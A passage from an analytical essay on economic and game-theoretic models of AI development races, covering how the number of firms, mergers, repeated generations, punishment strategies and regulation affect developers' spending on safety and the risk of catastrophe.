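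A simple example with the same trade-off shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 1. A firm that spends 25 percent of its resources on speed has a 25 percent risk of causing doom if it wins, and likewise for other percentages. Its chance of finishing in any month is proportional to the amount it spends on speed. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year, and if the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would arrive after 20 months on average. These are the equilibria:

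| Number of firms | Risk of doom | Average value of AGI to each firm when it arrives | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 13.7% | 0.73 | 10.9% |
| **2** | 21.9% | 0.17 | 21.2% |
| **3** | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| **4** | 26.6% | −0.08 | 26.9% |
| **6** | 28.1% | −0.16 | 28.7% |

With more than three firms, AGI makes the average firm worse off, but they all keep racing. Three is the critical market size in this example, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define as the number of firms beyond which firms race although achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains in an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm outside the market would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If one of the four firms in the example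 dropped out, the other three would still run a 25 percent risk of doom. The firm that left could then expect −0.25 when AGI arrived, which is worse than the −0.08 it could expect by staying. The shared loss fails to deter the firm from racing for much the same reason as in Tan's model.

The critical size also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the risk. In the example, doubling every firm's resources lowers the risk with two firms and raises it with four. Each firm compares winning now with letting the race continue, and when every firm has more resources, a race that continues will end sooner. If AGI has a positive expected value, this makes continuing more attractive, so a firm has less need to hurry and can spend a larger share on safety. If the expected value is negative, continuing brings a likely loss sooner, and only winning the prize would make up for it, so the firm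 spends a larger share on speed. With exactly three firms, the expected value is zero, so the timing of AGI makes no difference.

The changes in risk here are small, and their size depends on the numbers chosen. Their direction agrees with Dziuda's account, in which more resources may improve safety when there are few players because developers can then do more safety work while also developing faster. AGI arrives sooner in either case.

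Mattias Polborn, another of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model (Polborn 2025), the danger arises only if there are at least two competitors, but additional ones make the players less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, even if some value the prize more than others, and whether a given level can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. Moving from one developer to two may therefore matter much more than moving from two to three, and theory does not settle whether adding developers beyond the second increases or reduces the danger.

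### Labs that bring their own computing power

In Gan's model, a new lab brings as much computing power as each existing lab has, so no lab has to spread its resources more thinly. The labs still speed up, because each will delay another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by at least nr + κ(n − 1)π, the right-hand side of the racing condition given earlier.

| Number of labs | Required reduction in hazard per month | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
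|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **3** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **4** | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With a fourth lab, the part of the requirement due to discounting and uncounted hazard rises from 0.75 to 1 percent, and the part due to the prize rises from 7.5 to 9.6 percent. Each lab also has a business worth keeping whether or not it wins, so adding a lab lowers the prize from 50 to 43 percent of everything the labs stand to gain. The part due to the prize still rises because having another rival to take the prize from matters more than this smaller share.

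The value of a month rises only slowly as labs speed up, so a modest increase in the required reduction greatly changes the equilibrium research shares. Risk changes less because doubling the computing power in research does not double its pace. Four labs put nearly twice as large a share into research as three do, but finish only about three and a half months earlier.

These figures assume that adding labs does not add hazard by itself. At the same research share, four labs together are as dangerous as two, and each is responsible for a quarter of the hazard instead of half. Gan uses this assumption to isolate how the number of labs affects incentives, not to estimate how another lab would change the actual danger.

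The alternative is to keep each lab's own hazard fixed, so that every newcomer adds to the total. The required reduction is then 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Beyond three labs, each lab chooses a somewhat lower research share. A lab's own systems are equally dangerous however many rivals it has, so adding rivals gives it no more reason to ignore that danger. Each newcomer also adds a business that a catastrophe would destroy, so the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake.

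Gan finds that total risk rises with every added lab from one to five, even though each lab slows down slightly. If four labs each kept their research share at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would be 84 percent, compared with 75 percent for three, and the slowdown offsets only part of this increase. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether the labs' systems would fail for a shared reason or for separate ones, as does the risk added by a second racer in the earlier two-player games.

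### Waiting to learn from a rival

A developer can also learn from a competitor's experience whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. A private test never wrongly identifies a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. A firm that deploys early keeps more than half of the market if its system proves safe and the other firm follows.

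The two systems may share the same flaws, because developers use similar methods. In the extreme case, either both are safe or both are unsafe, and one firm's deployment tells the other everything it needs to know. Suppose a safe system earns 100 in each period, an unsafe one costs its owner 100, and firms that deploy together split the gains and losses equally. The table gives their expected profits in two situations:

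| | Perfect test, 55% chance that the systems are unsafe, early firm keeps 75% of the market | Test misses one unsafe system in four, 60% chance that the systems are unsafe, early firm keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both deploy now** | 17.5 each | 10 each |
| **One deploys, the other waits** | 23.75 and 11.25 | 4 and 16 |
| **Both wait** | 22.5 each | 6.9 each |

With the perfect test, both firms would be better off if both waited, since they would learn everything they need without exposing themselves to the risk. But each prefers to deploy now, regardless of what the other does, to secure the larger share of the market. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Their model can also produce a race driven by fear of missing out. If the early firm kept only 65 percent of the market in this case, neither would want to deploy alone, but each would deploy if it expected the other to,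 partly because two firms deploying together split the first-period loss.

With the weaker test, the firms' behaviour reverses. Deploying now would earn them 10 each, but each would rather let its rival deploy first. If the rival's system fails, the firm that waited avoids the loss, and if it succeeds, that firm enters the market knowing that its own system is safe. So neither deploys, each has to rely on a test that misses a quarter of unsafe systems, and they earn 6.9 each. Choi and colleagues also find that when the firms' systems have nothing in common and going first brings little advantage, firms can wait too long, each hoping that its rival will fail and leave it the whole market.

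"Too long" here means longer than the two firms would wait if they were maximising their combined profit. The delay may still benefit society, because firms pay for only part of the damage they cause. In the example with the weaker test, society is better off if both firms wait once the harm from an unsafe system reaches about 1.2 times the good a safe one does in a period. For the very large harms that concern most race models, the free-riding that costs the firms money may therefore benefit everyone else.

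As the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, the main distortion in the model changes from racing to waiting. Eventually the distortion disappears, because neither firm would deploy early even if they coordinated. Choi and colleagues find that racing becomes more likely when the first-mover advantage is larger and when the firms' technologies are more similar. Similarity has this effect because similar systems are more likely to both be safe. The firms would then have to share the market later, which makes an early start worth more.

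These results apply best to accidents that companies can survive and learn from. If the first failure were an irreversible catastrophe, nobody would be left to learn from it, and a rival's deployment would endanger a company rather than give it useful information. The model also has only two firms, so it shows how competition differs from coordination but not how adding a third or fourth firm would change the results. With more firms, each would presumably be more tempted to wait for another to go first, but it would also be more likely that one of them would.

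### Mergers, agreements and antitrust

Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But which teams merge can matter as much as how many remain. In the earlier example with public capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the leader's safety level equalled its lead of 0.2, so the risk was 80 percent. If the two strongest teams merged and kept a capability of 0.9, their lead over the remaining team would be 0.7 and the risk would fall to 30 percent. Merging the two weaker teams would also leave two competitors, but if their capabilities added up to 0.9, the merged team would draw level with the leader, which would have to give up all its precautions to stay in front.

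In Gan's model, reducing the number of labs lowers the risk much less than a common rule does, unless only one lab remains. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69. A single lab would choose the same pace as under the common rule, since it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the hazard it created. Removing a lab from the model differs somewhat from a merger, because each remaining lab has the same computing power as before, whereas a merged company would own both partners' chips and could move faster with the same research share.

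According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and new capabilities. The order matters if support lowers the risk only in a market below the critical size. Subsidizing every firm in a crowded market would then raise the risk. The economists also see merit in adding a public project that competes with private firms but puts safety before speed. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

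Companies could also stay separate and agree to slow down together, which would avoid concentrating ownership but might conflict with antitrust law. Gan points to US Department of Justice guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this guidance, qualifying joint ventures and work on standards are evaluated under a rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless. Signatories of the White House accord have already promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that this may cause antitrust concerns.

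Slower research would free computing power for customers but also make them wait longer for better systems. Gan's model does not include prices or demand, so it does not show whether customers would gain overall. Choi and colleagues list reports on AI from competition authorities in Britain, France, Portugal and Japan, and find that none systematically examines how competition affects safety. They suggest the authorities may regard safety as outside their field, or want more companies to enter the market so that their countries can keep up internationally.

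Having only a few developers also has disadvantages. Choi and colleagues cite the international AI safety report, prepared for the 2025 summit in Paris, which warns about single points of failure. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all depend on one or two AI models, a single flaw could disrupt all of them at once. Separate developers can also learn more. In the model by Choi and colleagues, if there is any early deployment, society does at least as well with both firms deploying as with one. The two firms split the market, so the initial exposure is the same, but it reveals the safety of two systems instead of one. To make a race to the bottom less likely, Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages and encouraging a variety of technical approaches, for example by supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download, and by giving academic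 researchers more computing power and data.

Concentration may also be difficult to reverse. Researchers at RAND use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting dominance because better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another. Rivals can then no longer catch up through market competition or changes in policy. Their model concerns competing blocs of countries, but Choi and colleagues describe a similar process among companies, in which a lab with better AI uses it to build the next version faster. A merger that gave the leader a comfortable lead could therefore make it safer, as the precipice model predicts, but also leave it with power that nobody could later take away. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas leave out this second effect, because the race ends when somebody wins and the only harm included is an AI disaster.

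## Paying for safety once or in every generation

In the precipice model, a team gives up some of its lead to be safe, wins, and never needs the lead again. A developer that goes on to build another system starts with whatever lead it has left, and may have to give up more of it to make that system safe.

A one-off safety cost is a delay or expense that a developer bears once during the race, however many systems it builds. A recurring safety cost is one it bears again with every generation of systems. For example, inventing a method for finding hidden flaws in AI systems is a one-off cost if the method keeps working on later systems, but spending two months applying it to each new system is a recurring cost.

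The absolute delay from a precaution is how much later the developer's own system arrives. The relative delay is that amount minus any delay the rival accepts in the same generation. Only the relative delay reduces a lead. If two developers each spend two months on tests, both finish two months later and neither gains on the other.

### A lead as a budget

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its only rival. The table shows how many months of its lead remain after each generation.

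| What the leader spends on safety | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 months, once** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **2 months each time** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 behind |
| **2 months each time; the rival spends 1** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **2 months each time; the rival spends 2, or the leader regains 2** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The six-month lead survives a single four-month delay, but a two-month delay in every generation uses it up in three generations. The number of generations a lead lasts is its length divided by the net loss per generation. Anything else that helps the rival catch up adds to that loss. If copying the leader's work also saves the rival a month per generation, the lead lasts two generations instead of three.

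Frequent releases also use up a lead faster. A two-month round of tests takes up two months a year at a company that builds one generation a year, and six months at a company that builds three.

How companies compete for customers partly determines whether a leader can renew its lead. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, modelled two firms that bid for a series of patents, each on a better technology than the last. If the firms compete fiercely on price, the leader wins every patent and moves further ahead. The loser's costs set the price, so a patent is worth more to the leader, whose rival has the older technology. If competition is gentler and each invention is modest, the laggard tends to gain more from the next patent, and the firms take turns leading.

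### The precipice model over several generations

The extension below is an original, unpublished calculation. It starts from the equilibrium Armstrong and colleagues found for teams that know each other's capabilities, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity.

The extension further assumes that the same two teams, A and B, compete in every generation and that enmity e is 1. A team's capability in each new generation is its score from the last one plus progress that is the same for both, so a team never recovers the speed it gives up for safety. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of earlier generations, and one disaster ends the race for everyone. If the scores tie, the team that started the generation ahead wins. Winning a generation gives no advantage in the next.

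Suppose A starts with a lead of 0.6 and both teams treat each generation as the only one. A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0, which makes their scores equal. The scores also tie at lower levels of enmity e, provided A's lead is smaller than e. A then enters the second generation with no lead, so the equilibrium safety level is 0 and disaster is certain.

A could plan ahead and use a third of its lead in each of three generations, while B still takes no precautions. Each generation would then be safe with probability 0.2, and all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. No other division of the lead gives a better chance. If A's lead returned to 0.6 before every generation, A could choose a safety level of 0.6 each time, and the chance that all three are safe would be 21.6 percent.

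These are the chances that every generation is safe:

| Number of generations | A uses its whole lead at once | A spreads its lead evenly | A's lead returns to 0.6 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **2** | 0% | 9% | 36% |
| **3** | 0% | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| **5** | 0% | 0.002% | 7.8% |

A's best use of its lead depends on when the prize arrives. If A gets nothing until the third generation is safely finished, it does best to spread the lead. But if each safe generation brings its own prize of 1, A expects only about 0.25 from spreading the lead and 0.6 from using it all at once. Using it all at once gives A a 60 percent chance of one prize, but makes disaster certain in the next generation.

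The chances are so low partly because a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that a generation built without precautions carries a 10 percent risk, and that a safety level of s removes a fraction s of that risk. At e = 1, the teams' safety levels stay the same. The chance of three safe generations is then about 78 percent whether A spreads its lead or uses it all at once, and 88 percent if the lead is renewed. When each generation is only mildly dangerous, how A divides its lead hardly matters, but renewing the lead still helps.

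The result also depends on how much capability a developer gives up for safety. Here, full safety reduces capability by one point in every generation, as it did in the single race. If each generation were a smaller step and its precautions reduced capability by only a third as much, the original lead of 0.6 would be enough for a safety level of 0.6 in each of three generations, and the chance would be 21.6 percent even if the lead were never renewed.

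Lower enmity lets A take more care for the same loss of lead. If e is 0.5 and B always takes half as much care as A, each unit of safety reduces A's lead by only half a unit. A can then choose a safety level of 0.4 in each of three generations, which raises the chance that all three are safe from 0.8 to 6.4 percent. If the lead returned to 0.6 each generation, A could choose full safety throughout. A common rule that held both teams to full safety would also remove the risk, without reducing A's lead.

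### Punishing a careless rival

The teams in this calculation never react to each other's past conduct, whereas in the first section's repeated game, the threat of a reaction could keep two developers careful. Those developers follow a strategy economists call a grim trigger, in which each takes care until the first breach and never afterwards.

Let R be a developer's payoff from a generation when both developers take care, T its payoff when only it is careless, and P its payoff when both are careless. Each generation counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ combines the chance that another generation follows with the developer's impatience.

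A developer that always takes care expects R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A developer that turns careless gets T once and P in every later generation, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Taking care is at least as good when

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

The first section's payoffs (R = 50, T = 80 and P = 40) produce the 75 percent threshold for δ given there. A developer that breaches gains 30 once and loses 10 in every later generation, so it has no reason to breach if it expects at least three more. If a disaster ends the game for both developers, the threshold falls to about 55 percent.

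The condition assumes that the other developer will still be able to compete after a breach. Suppose that disasters again spoil only one generation, but a breach has a 10 percent chance of putting the careless developer permanently out of reach. That developer could then be careful without being overtaken, and would earn 100 in every later generation. Its average payoff after a breach rises from 40 to 46, so it loses only 4 per generation, and the required δ rises to 88 percent. If the chance of getting out of reach is more than one in six, no amount of patience is enough to deter a breach. A lead that renews itself therefore lets a careful leader invest more in safety, but also makes it more tempting to get ahead by being careless.

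Developers see little of each other's safety work, so they can mistake care for carelessness, which can also undo the agreement. When δ is 80 percent, mutual care stops being an equilibrium if they make this mistake in more than one generation in 16.

The threat also fails if both developers know which generation will be the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that generation, so both are careless in it. Because they will be careless in the last generation whatever happens, it can't serve as punishment for a breach in the one before, so both are careless there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. This unravelling does not occur if mutual care is already an equilibrium in a single generation, as it was when each developer valued a disaster at −200.

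Even in a race with no known end, carrying out the threat would hurt both developers. They would face a one-in-five risk of disaster in every later generation, and would both be better off forgiving the breach. A developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to stay careful. Still, the basic mechanism doesn't depend on separate rounds. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of future racing can sustain pacing in a model where firms can change speed at any moment.

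### When a laggard gives up

A leader can also slow down if its rival quits. In a patent race, a firm that loses gets nothing back for its research spending, so it may prefer to quit once it falls behind.

Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that a tiny head start can be enough to make a rival quit. In one of their models, research becomes more productive with experience, and the patent is valuable enough to reward one firm's research but not two firms'. If both stay in, the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to carry on whatever its rival does. The laggard would then have to quit. Because it can foresee this, it quits at the start to save its money, even though it could still make the discovery first by luck.

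A firm that is behind has a reason to stay in the race if it might take the lead. When research has two stages, it may finish the first stage early and become the firm most likely to win. Fudenberg and colleagues found that delays in learning about a rival's progress have a similar effect. In their example, a firm can advance one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after the period ends. If the firms are level near the finish, both take two steps. If one is at least two steps behind, it drops out and the leader goes back to one step per period. A firm that is one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps to try to catch up, so the leader sometimes takes two steps as well.

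When information travels faster in the patent race, a smaller lead is enough to make a laggard quit. In the precipice model, by contrast, a leader that discovers a close rival drops most of its precautions. A larger prize discourages firms in the patent race from slowing down, because it makes them compete hard from further away and gives a laggard more reason to try to catch up.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. Whether a player is far enough ahead to make its rival give up depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. In an example from Vickers, where progress grows with the square root of spending, a player that values the prize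 four times as much as an equally patient rival can be almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, presents a simplified version of this race. Two players take turns, each starting three steps from the finish. Taking one step costs 1, taking two at once costs 4, and winning is worth between 6 and 7. The player who moves first takes one step at a time and wins at a total cost of 3. The other player never moves because, if each had taken one step, the leader would take its last two steps at once and win.

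The leader must have enough resources for this response. If its total spending were capped at 3, it would lose the race, even though it would have won by spending only 3 without the cap. A leading AI company may be in a similar position. It can go slowly while its rivals believe it could speed up, so a binding promise to stay slow whatever they did might bring a laggard back into the race.

When progress depends on luck, laggards reduce their effort but don't quit. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Vickers had calculated efforts for such a race in his thesis two years earlier. The table shows both firms' efforts when the leader has one stage left, on a scale where each firm's effort is 100 when the two are level. The chances of winning follow from these efforts.

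| Stages the follower has left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| **2** | 57 | 38 | 80% |
| **3** | 25 | 10 | 94% |

A leader two stages ahead can cut its effort to a quarter and still be almost certain to win, because the follower cuts its own effort even more.

Vickers also considered a contest with no fixed finish, which ends when one firm gets a set number of stages ahead. This may be closer to AI development. If the winner needs a three-stage lead, a firm that is one stage ahead wins 81 percent of the time. A firm that is two stages ahead puts in half as much effort as it would in a level race, and the follower puts in an eighth as much.

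The leaders in these models slow down to save money, and an AI company could use the time it gained for something other than safety. Fudenberg and colleagues also assume a firm can never rejoin the race once it stops its research, which rules out the repeated punishments that a grim trigger strategy relies on.

AI companies may also have less reason to quit than firms in a patent race, because the second-best AI company can still sell its products, while a firm that comes second in a patent race gets nothing. In patent race models, a laggard drops out because going faster takes money, which it loses if its rival wins. In the precipice model, going faster means taking risks that hurt the laggard only if it wins, so it drops its precautions instead. A real AI company that falls behind faces both the expense and the risk. The price of computing power gives it a reason to quit, but skipping safety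 work saves money as well as time and so makes it cheaper to stay in the race.

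## A race in which safety is chosen in every round

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts model a race in which AI developers can save time and money by skipping safety work in any round. They ask when this behavior would spread among developers and when it would leave them worse off. The answer depends on the length of the race, because developers pay for safety in every round but can win the final prize only once.

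### The rules

Two developers compete to dominate a field through AI, and doing so takes W steps of progress. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves the developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward v steps, where v is greater than 1. A developer that always works unsafely therefore finishes in W/v rounds.

In each round, the developers also share a market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. An unsafe developer has a probability q of being caught taking shortcuts, in which case it earns nothing from the market that round. The first developer to complete all W steps wins a prize, B, and two that finish together split it.

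An unsafe winner can lose everything it has earned, including the prize, in a disaster. The probability of a disaster is p if the winner was unsafe in every round and half of p if it was unsafe in half of them. The payoff formulas include no disaster risk for a developer that finishes second, even if it was unsafe in every round.

With b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0, a developer earns the following in one round, before any prize or disaster:

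| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, and two unsafe developers each earn more than two safe ones because they don't pay for safety. The only reason to work safely is the possible disaster at the end. Fernández Domingos and Han later used the same four payoffs in their experiment with people.

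A developer in the model follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer is safe in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Against a rival that is always unsafe, it acts like the grim trigger in the last section, playing safe in the first round and unsafe in every round after that.

### How a strategy spreads

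Developers in this model do not work out a best response. They belong to a population, typically of 100, whose members race each other in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff per round with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The probability that it does so is

1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more the other developer earns and β is how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0.1, a developer copies another that earns 10 more per round 73 percent of the time, and one that earns the same amount half the time.

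Developers sometimes try a strategy at random. If this happens rarely, all developers use the same strategy most of the time, until another one takes over. The researchers predict which strategy will be most common by comparing how easily each can replace the others.

The analysis compares strategies by risk dominance. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to use either. In a large population, a single developer using the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to convert everyone else than a single developer using the other. A risk-dominant strategy can still leave everybody worse off than the alternative.

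This process fits an industry in which many firms compete repeatedly in different fields, but it fits a handful of leading AI companies less well. It also cannot describe a catastrophe that ends the industry, because the population has to survive each disaster to learn from it.

### Short races

In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the market benefit b and the safety cost c. If W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1, the prize is worth 100 per round. The thresholds for p therefore depend almost entirely on the prize.

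Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish v times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being safe when

B/(2W) > (1 − p)vB/(2W), or **p > 1 − 1/v**

Whether safety spreads depends on how each strategy does against both kinds of rival. A safe developer earns B/(2W) against another safe one and no prize against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and splits it with an unsafe one. Safety is therefore risk-dominant when

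B/(2W) > (1 − p)(vB/W + vB/(2W)), or **p > 1 − 1/(3v)**

At v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, matching the figures in *To regulate or not*. Below 33 percent, carelessness spreads and leaves the developers better off. Between the thresholds, carelessness still spreads, but the developers would be better off if all were safe. Above 78 percent, safety spreads on its own.

These are the payoffs per round in the 100-round race, including the small contributions from b and c:

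| Probability of disaster, p | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| **60%** | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| **90%** | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma at 60 percent and a coordination game at 90 percent. Even at 90 percent, a developer whose rivals are all careless would do worse by becoming safe. Safety can take over in the model because random experiments sometimes produce a group of safe developers, and once about one developer in six is safe, safe developers do better than careless ones. An industry with only three or four companies might never produce such a group.

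Conditional safety barely changes the thresholds in a short race. A conditionally safe developer learns after one round that its rival is careless, but by then it is half a step behind. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival finishes first and takes the whole prize. In the repeated games of earlier sections, a careless developer risked losing payoffs in many later rounds. Here most of its potential gain is the prize, which it can secure by being careless for one round before the other developer responds.

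That result depends on the rule that the slightest lead always wins. If luck also mattered, so that a developer half a step behind in a 100-step race had a nearly even chance of winning, conditional safety would spread whenever p exceeded 33 percent, and the trouble zone would disappear.

The thresholds also depend on counting payoffs per round. A developer that finishes in two thirds of the time earns its prize at 1.5 times the rate, a measure that makes sense if it can start another race straight away. If developers cared only about their total payoff from a single race, two careless developers would gain nothing by finishing sooner. Both would do better by being safe at almost any level of risk, but safety would spread only if the risk exceeded 67 percent. The range of risks where safety would benefit both without spreading would therefore be wider in a one-off race.

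The zone is also wider because of the assumption that nobody gets the prize when an unsafe winner suffers a disaster. If a safe rival could then finish the race and collect the prize, safety would start to spread at about 54 percent instead of 78 percent. A careful AI company could do this only if it still had customers and permission to continue after its rival's disaster.

### Long races

In a long race, the prize is so distant that B/W is tiny compared with b and c, so developers care mainly about what they earn along the way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most models of AI races focus on winner-takes-all contests, although advanced AI might support several solutions at once. The long race is closer to a market in which several solutions coexist.

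When two safe developers compete, each earns b/2 − c per round. When two unsafe developers compete, each earns b/2 on average if nobody ever discovers their shortcuts, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Mutual safety is then better when p exceeds 2c/b. If discovery is possible, the condition becomes

**p > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − q²))**

The term q² appears because the two unsafe developers lose the market benefit only if both are discovered in the same round. If only one is discovered, the other takes the whole market.

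Conditional safety does much better in a long race. Losing the first round hardly matters, and afterwards the developer earns as much from the market as its careless rival. It earns b/2 against that rival and b/2 − c against another conditionally safe developer, while a careless developer expects (1 − p)b/2 against either. With q = 0, conditional safety therefore spreads when b − c > (1 − p)b, or

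**p > c/b**

This is half the threshold at which mutual safety becomes better for the developers. Unconditional safety needs a higher risk, because a developer that stays safe against a careless rival keeps paying for safety while earning a smaller share of the market. It spreads when

**p > (4c(1 + v) + 2b(v − 1))/(b(1 + 3v))**

The full payoff formulas also cover races of intermediate length. The thresholds below use B = 10,000 and the same values as before for the other quantities:

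| Number of rounds | Mutual safety is better above | Conditional safety spreads above | Unconditional safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 34% | 77% | 78% |
| **1,000** | 37% | 70% | 75% |
| **10,000** | 45% | 44% | 68% |
| **1,000,000** | 50% | 25% | 64% |

A developer that is safe throughout a 100-round race spends 100 on safety, or 1 percent of the prize. Over a million rounds, it spends 100 times the prize. Raising c, the cost of safety per round, from 1 to 1.5 therefore moves the threshold for mutual safety only from 33.8 to 34.4 percent in the shortest race, but from 50 to 75 percent in the longest. If c rises to 2, safe developers earn nothing from the market in a long race, and mutual safety is not worth its cost unless disaster is certain.

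Safety work also takes time in every round. This lost time drives developers' choices in a short race, where it decides who wins the prize. The cost of the work drives their choices in a long race, where v has no effect on the thresholds for mutual or conditional safety. A subsidy for safety work would therefore do little in a short race unless it also made that work faster.

Between 25 and 50 percent in the million-round race, conditional safety spreads even though the developers would earn more if all were careless. At 30 percent, two careless developers would each earn 1.4 per round on average, compared with 1 for two safe ones. The researchers conclude that policy should promote risk-taking in this range.

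That advice is poorly supported. The market benefit is the same however fast the developers work, and the prize is negligible, so they gain from carelessness only by avoiding safety costs. Nothing in the model suggests that anyone would get better products.

Conditional safety also spreads too easily because the developer using it works unsafely in every round but the first, yet finishes second and so escapes any disaster. The researchers test a version in which a disaster caused by an unsafe winner also destroys its rival's earnings. In that version, conditional safety spreads only above 50 percent, the same range in which the developers benefit from it.

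A more serious problem in applying the model to AI is that p is the risk for the whole race, however long it lasts, so a developer that is always careless runs the same risk over a million rounds as over 100. If each careless round instead carried its own risk of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be about 10 percent after 100 rounds, 63 percent after 1,000 and more than 99.99 percent after 10,000. If every new generation of systems brings a new danger, a long race gives developers more reason to be careful, and the case for promoting risk-taking largely disappears.

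### Where regulation helps

By the model's standard, a rule that forces developers to be safe in a short race helps only in the trouble zone. When p is 60 percent, the rule raises each developer's payoff from 31 to 51 per round. When p is 10 percent, it cuts the payoff from 69 to 51 by forbidding speed that is worth the risk. When p is above 78 percent, safety would spread without the rule.

A regulator would therefore need to know the risk early. That may be impossible, because people often learn what a technology does only after it is in wide use, when controlling it has become difficult. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

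The standard is questionable because it counts only the developers' payoffs. Suppose each disaster does nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer. The probability of disaster above which safety is better overall then falls to a tenth of its previous value, from 33 to 3.3 percent in a short race and from 50 to 5 percent in a long one. Developers would still respond only to their own losses, so the trouble zone in a short race would run from 3.3 to 78 percent. The warning about over-regulation makes sense for products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, but it is a weak argument when a disaster would harm millions of people.

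Monitoring also works differently in the two kinds of race. If regulators catch a developer in a short race, it loses some market income but can still win the prize, so even a long ban from the market would barely affect its choice. In a long race, market income matters most. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent per round, unconditional safety spreads at any level of risk, although the developers would earn more from carelessness when p is below 33 percent.

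### More than two developers

Adding developers to a short race leaves the threshold for mutual safety at 1 − 1/v but raises the one above which safety spreads. With n developers, it becomes

**p > 1 − 1/(nHv), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n**

At v = 1.5, the threshold is 78 percent with two developers, 88 percent with three and 94 percent with five. It rises because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless developer, and one is enough to keep all the safe ones from winning the prize.

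In a long race, the total market benefit stays the same however many developers share it, but each developer bears its own safety cost, so the total cost rises with their number. With a benefit of b = 6, a safety cost of c = 1 and no chance that unsafe developers are discovered, mutual safety is better for two developers when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent, and for five when it is above 83 percent. Conditional safety spreads above 17 percent in both cases. The range in which developers take more care than is in their interest therefore grows from 17–33 percent to 17–83 percent. If one developer's safety work could also serve the others, the total cost would not rise in this way.

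### Influential developers

Real developers are not equally connected. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the model on networks where each developer races against and copies only its neighbours. Developers are either always safe or always unsafe.

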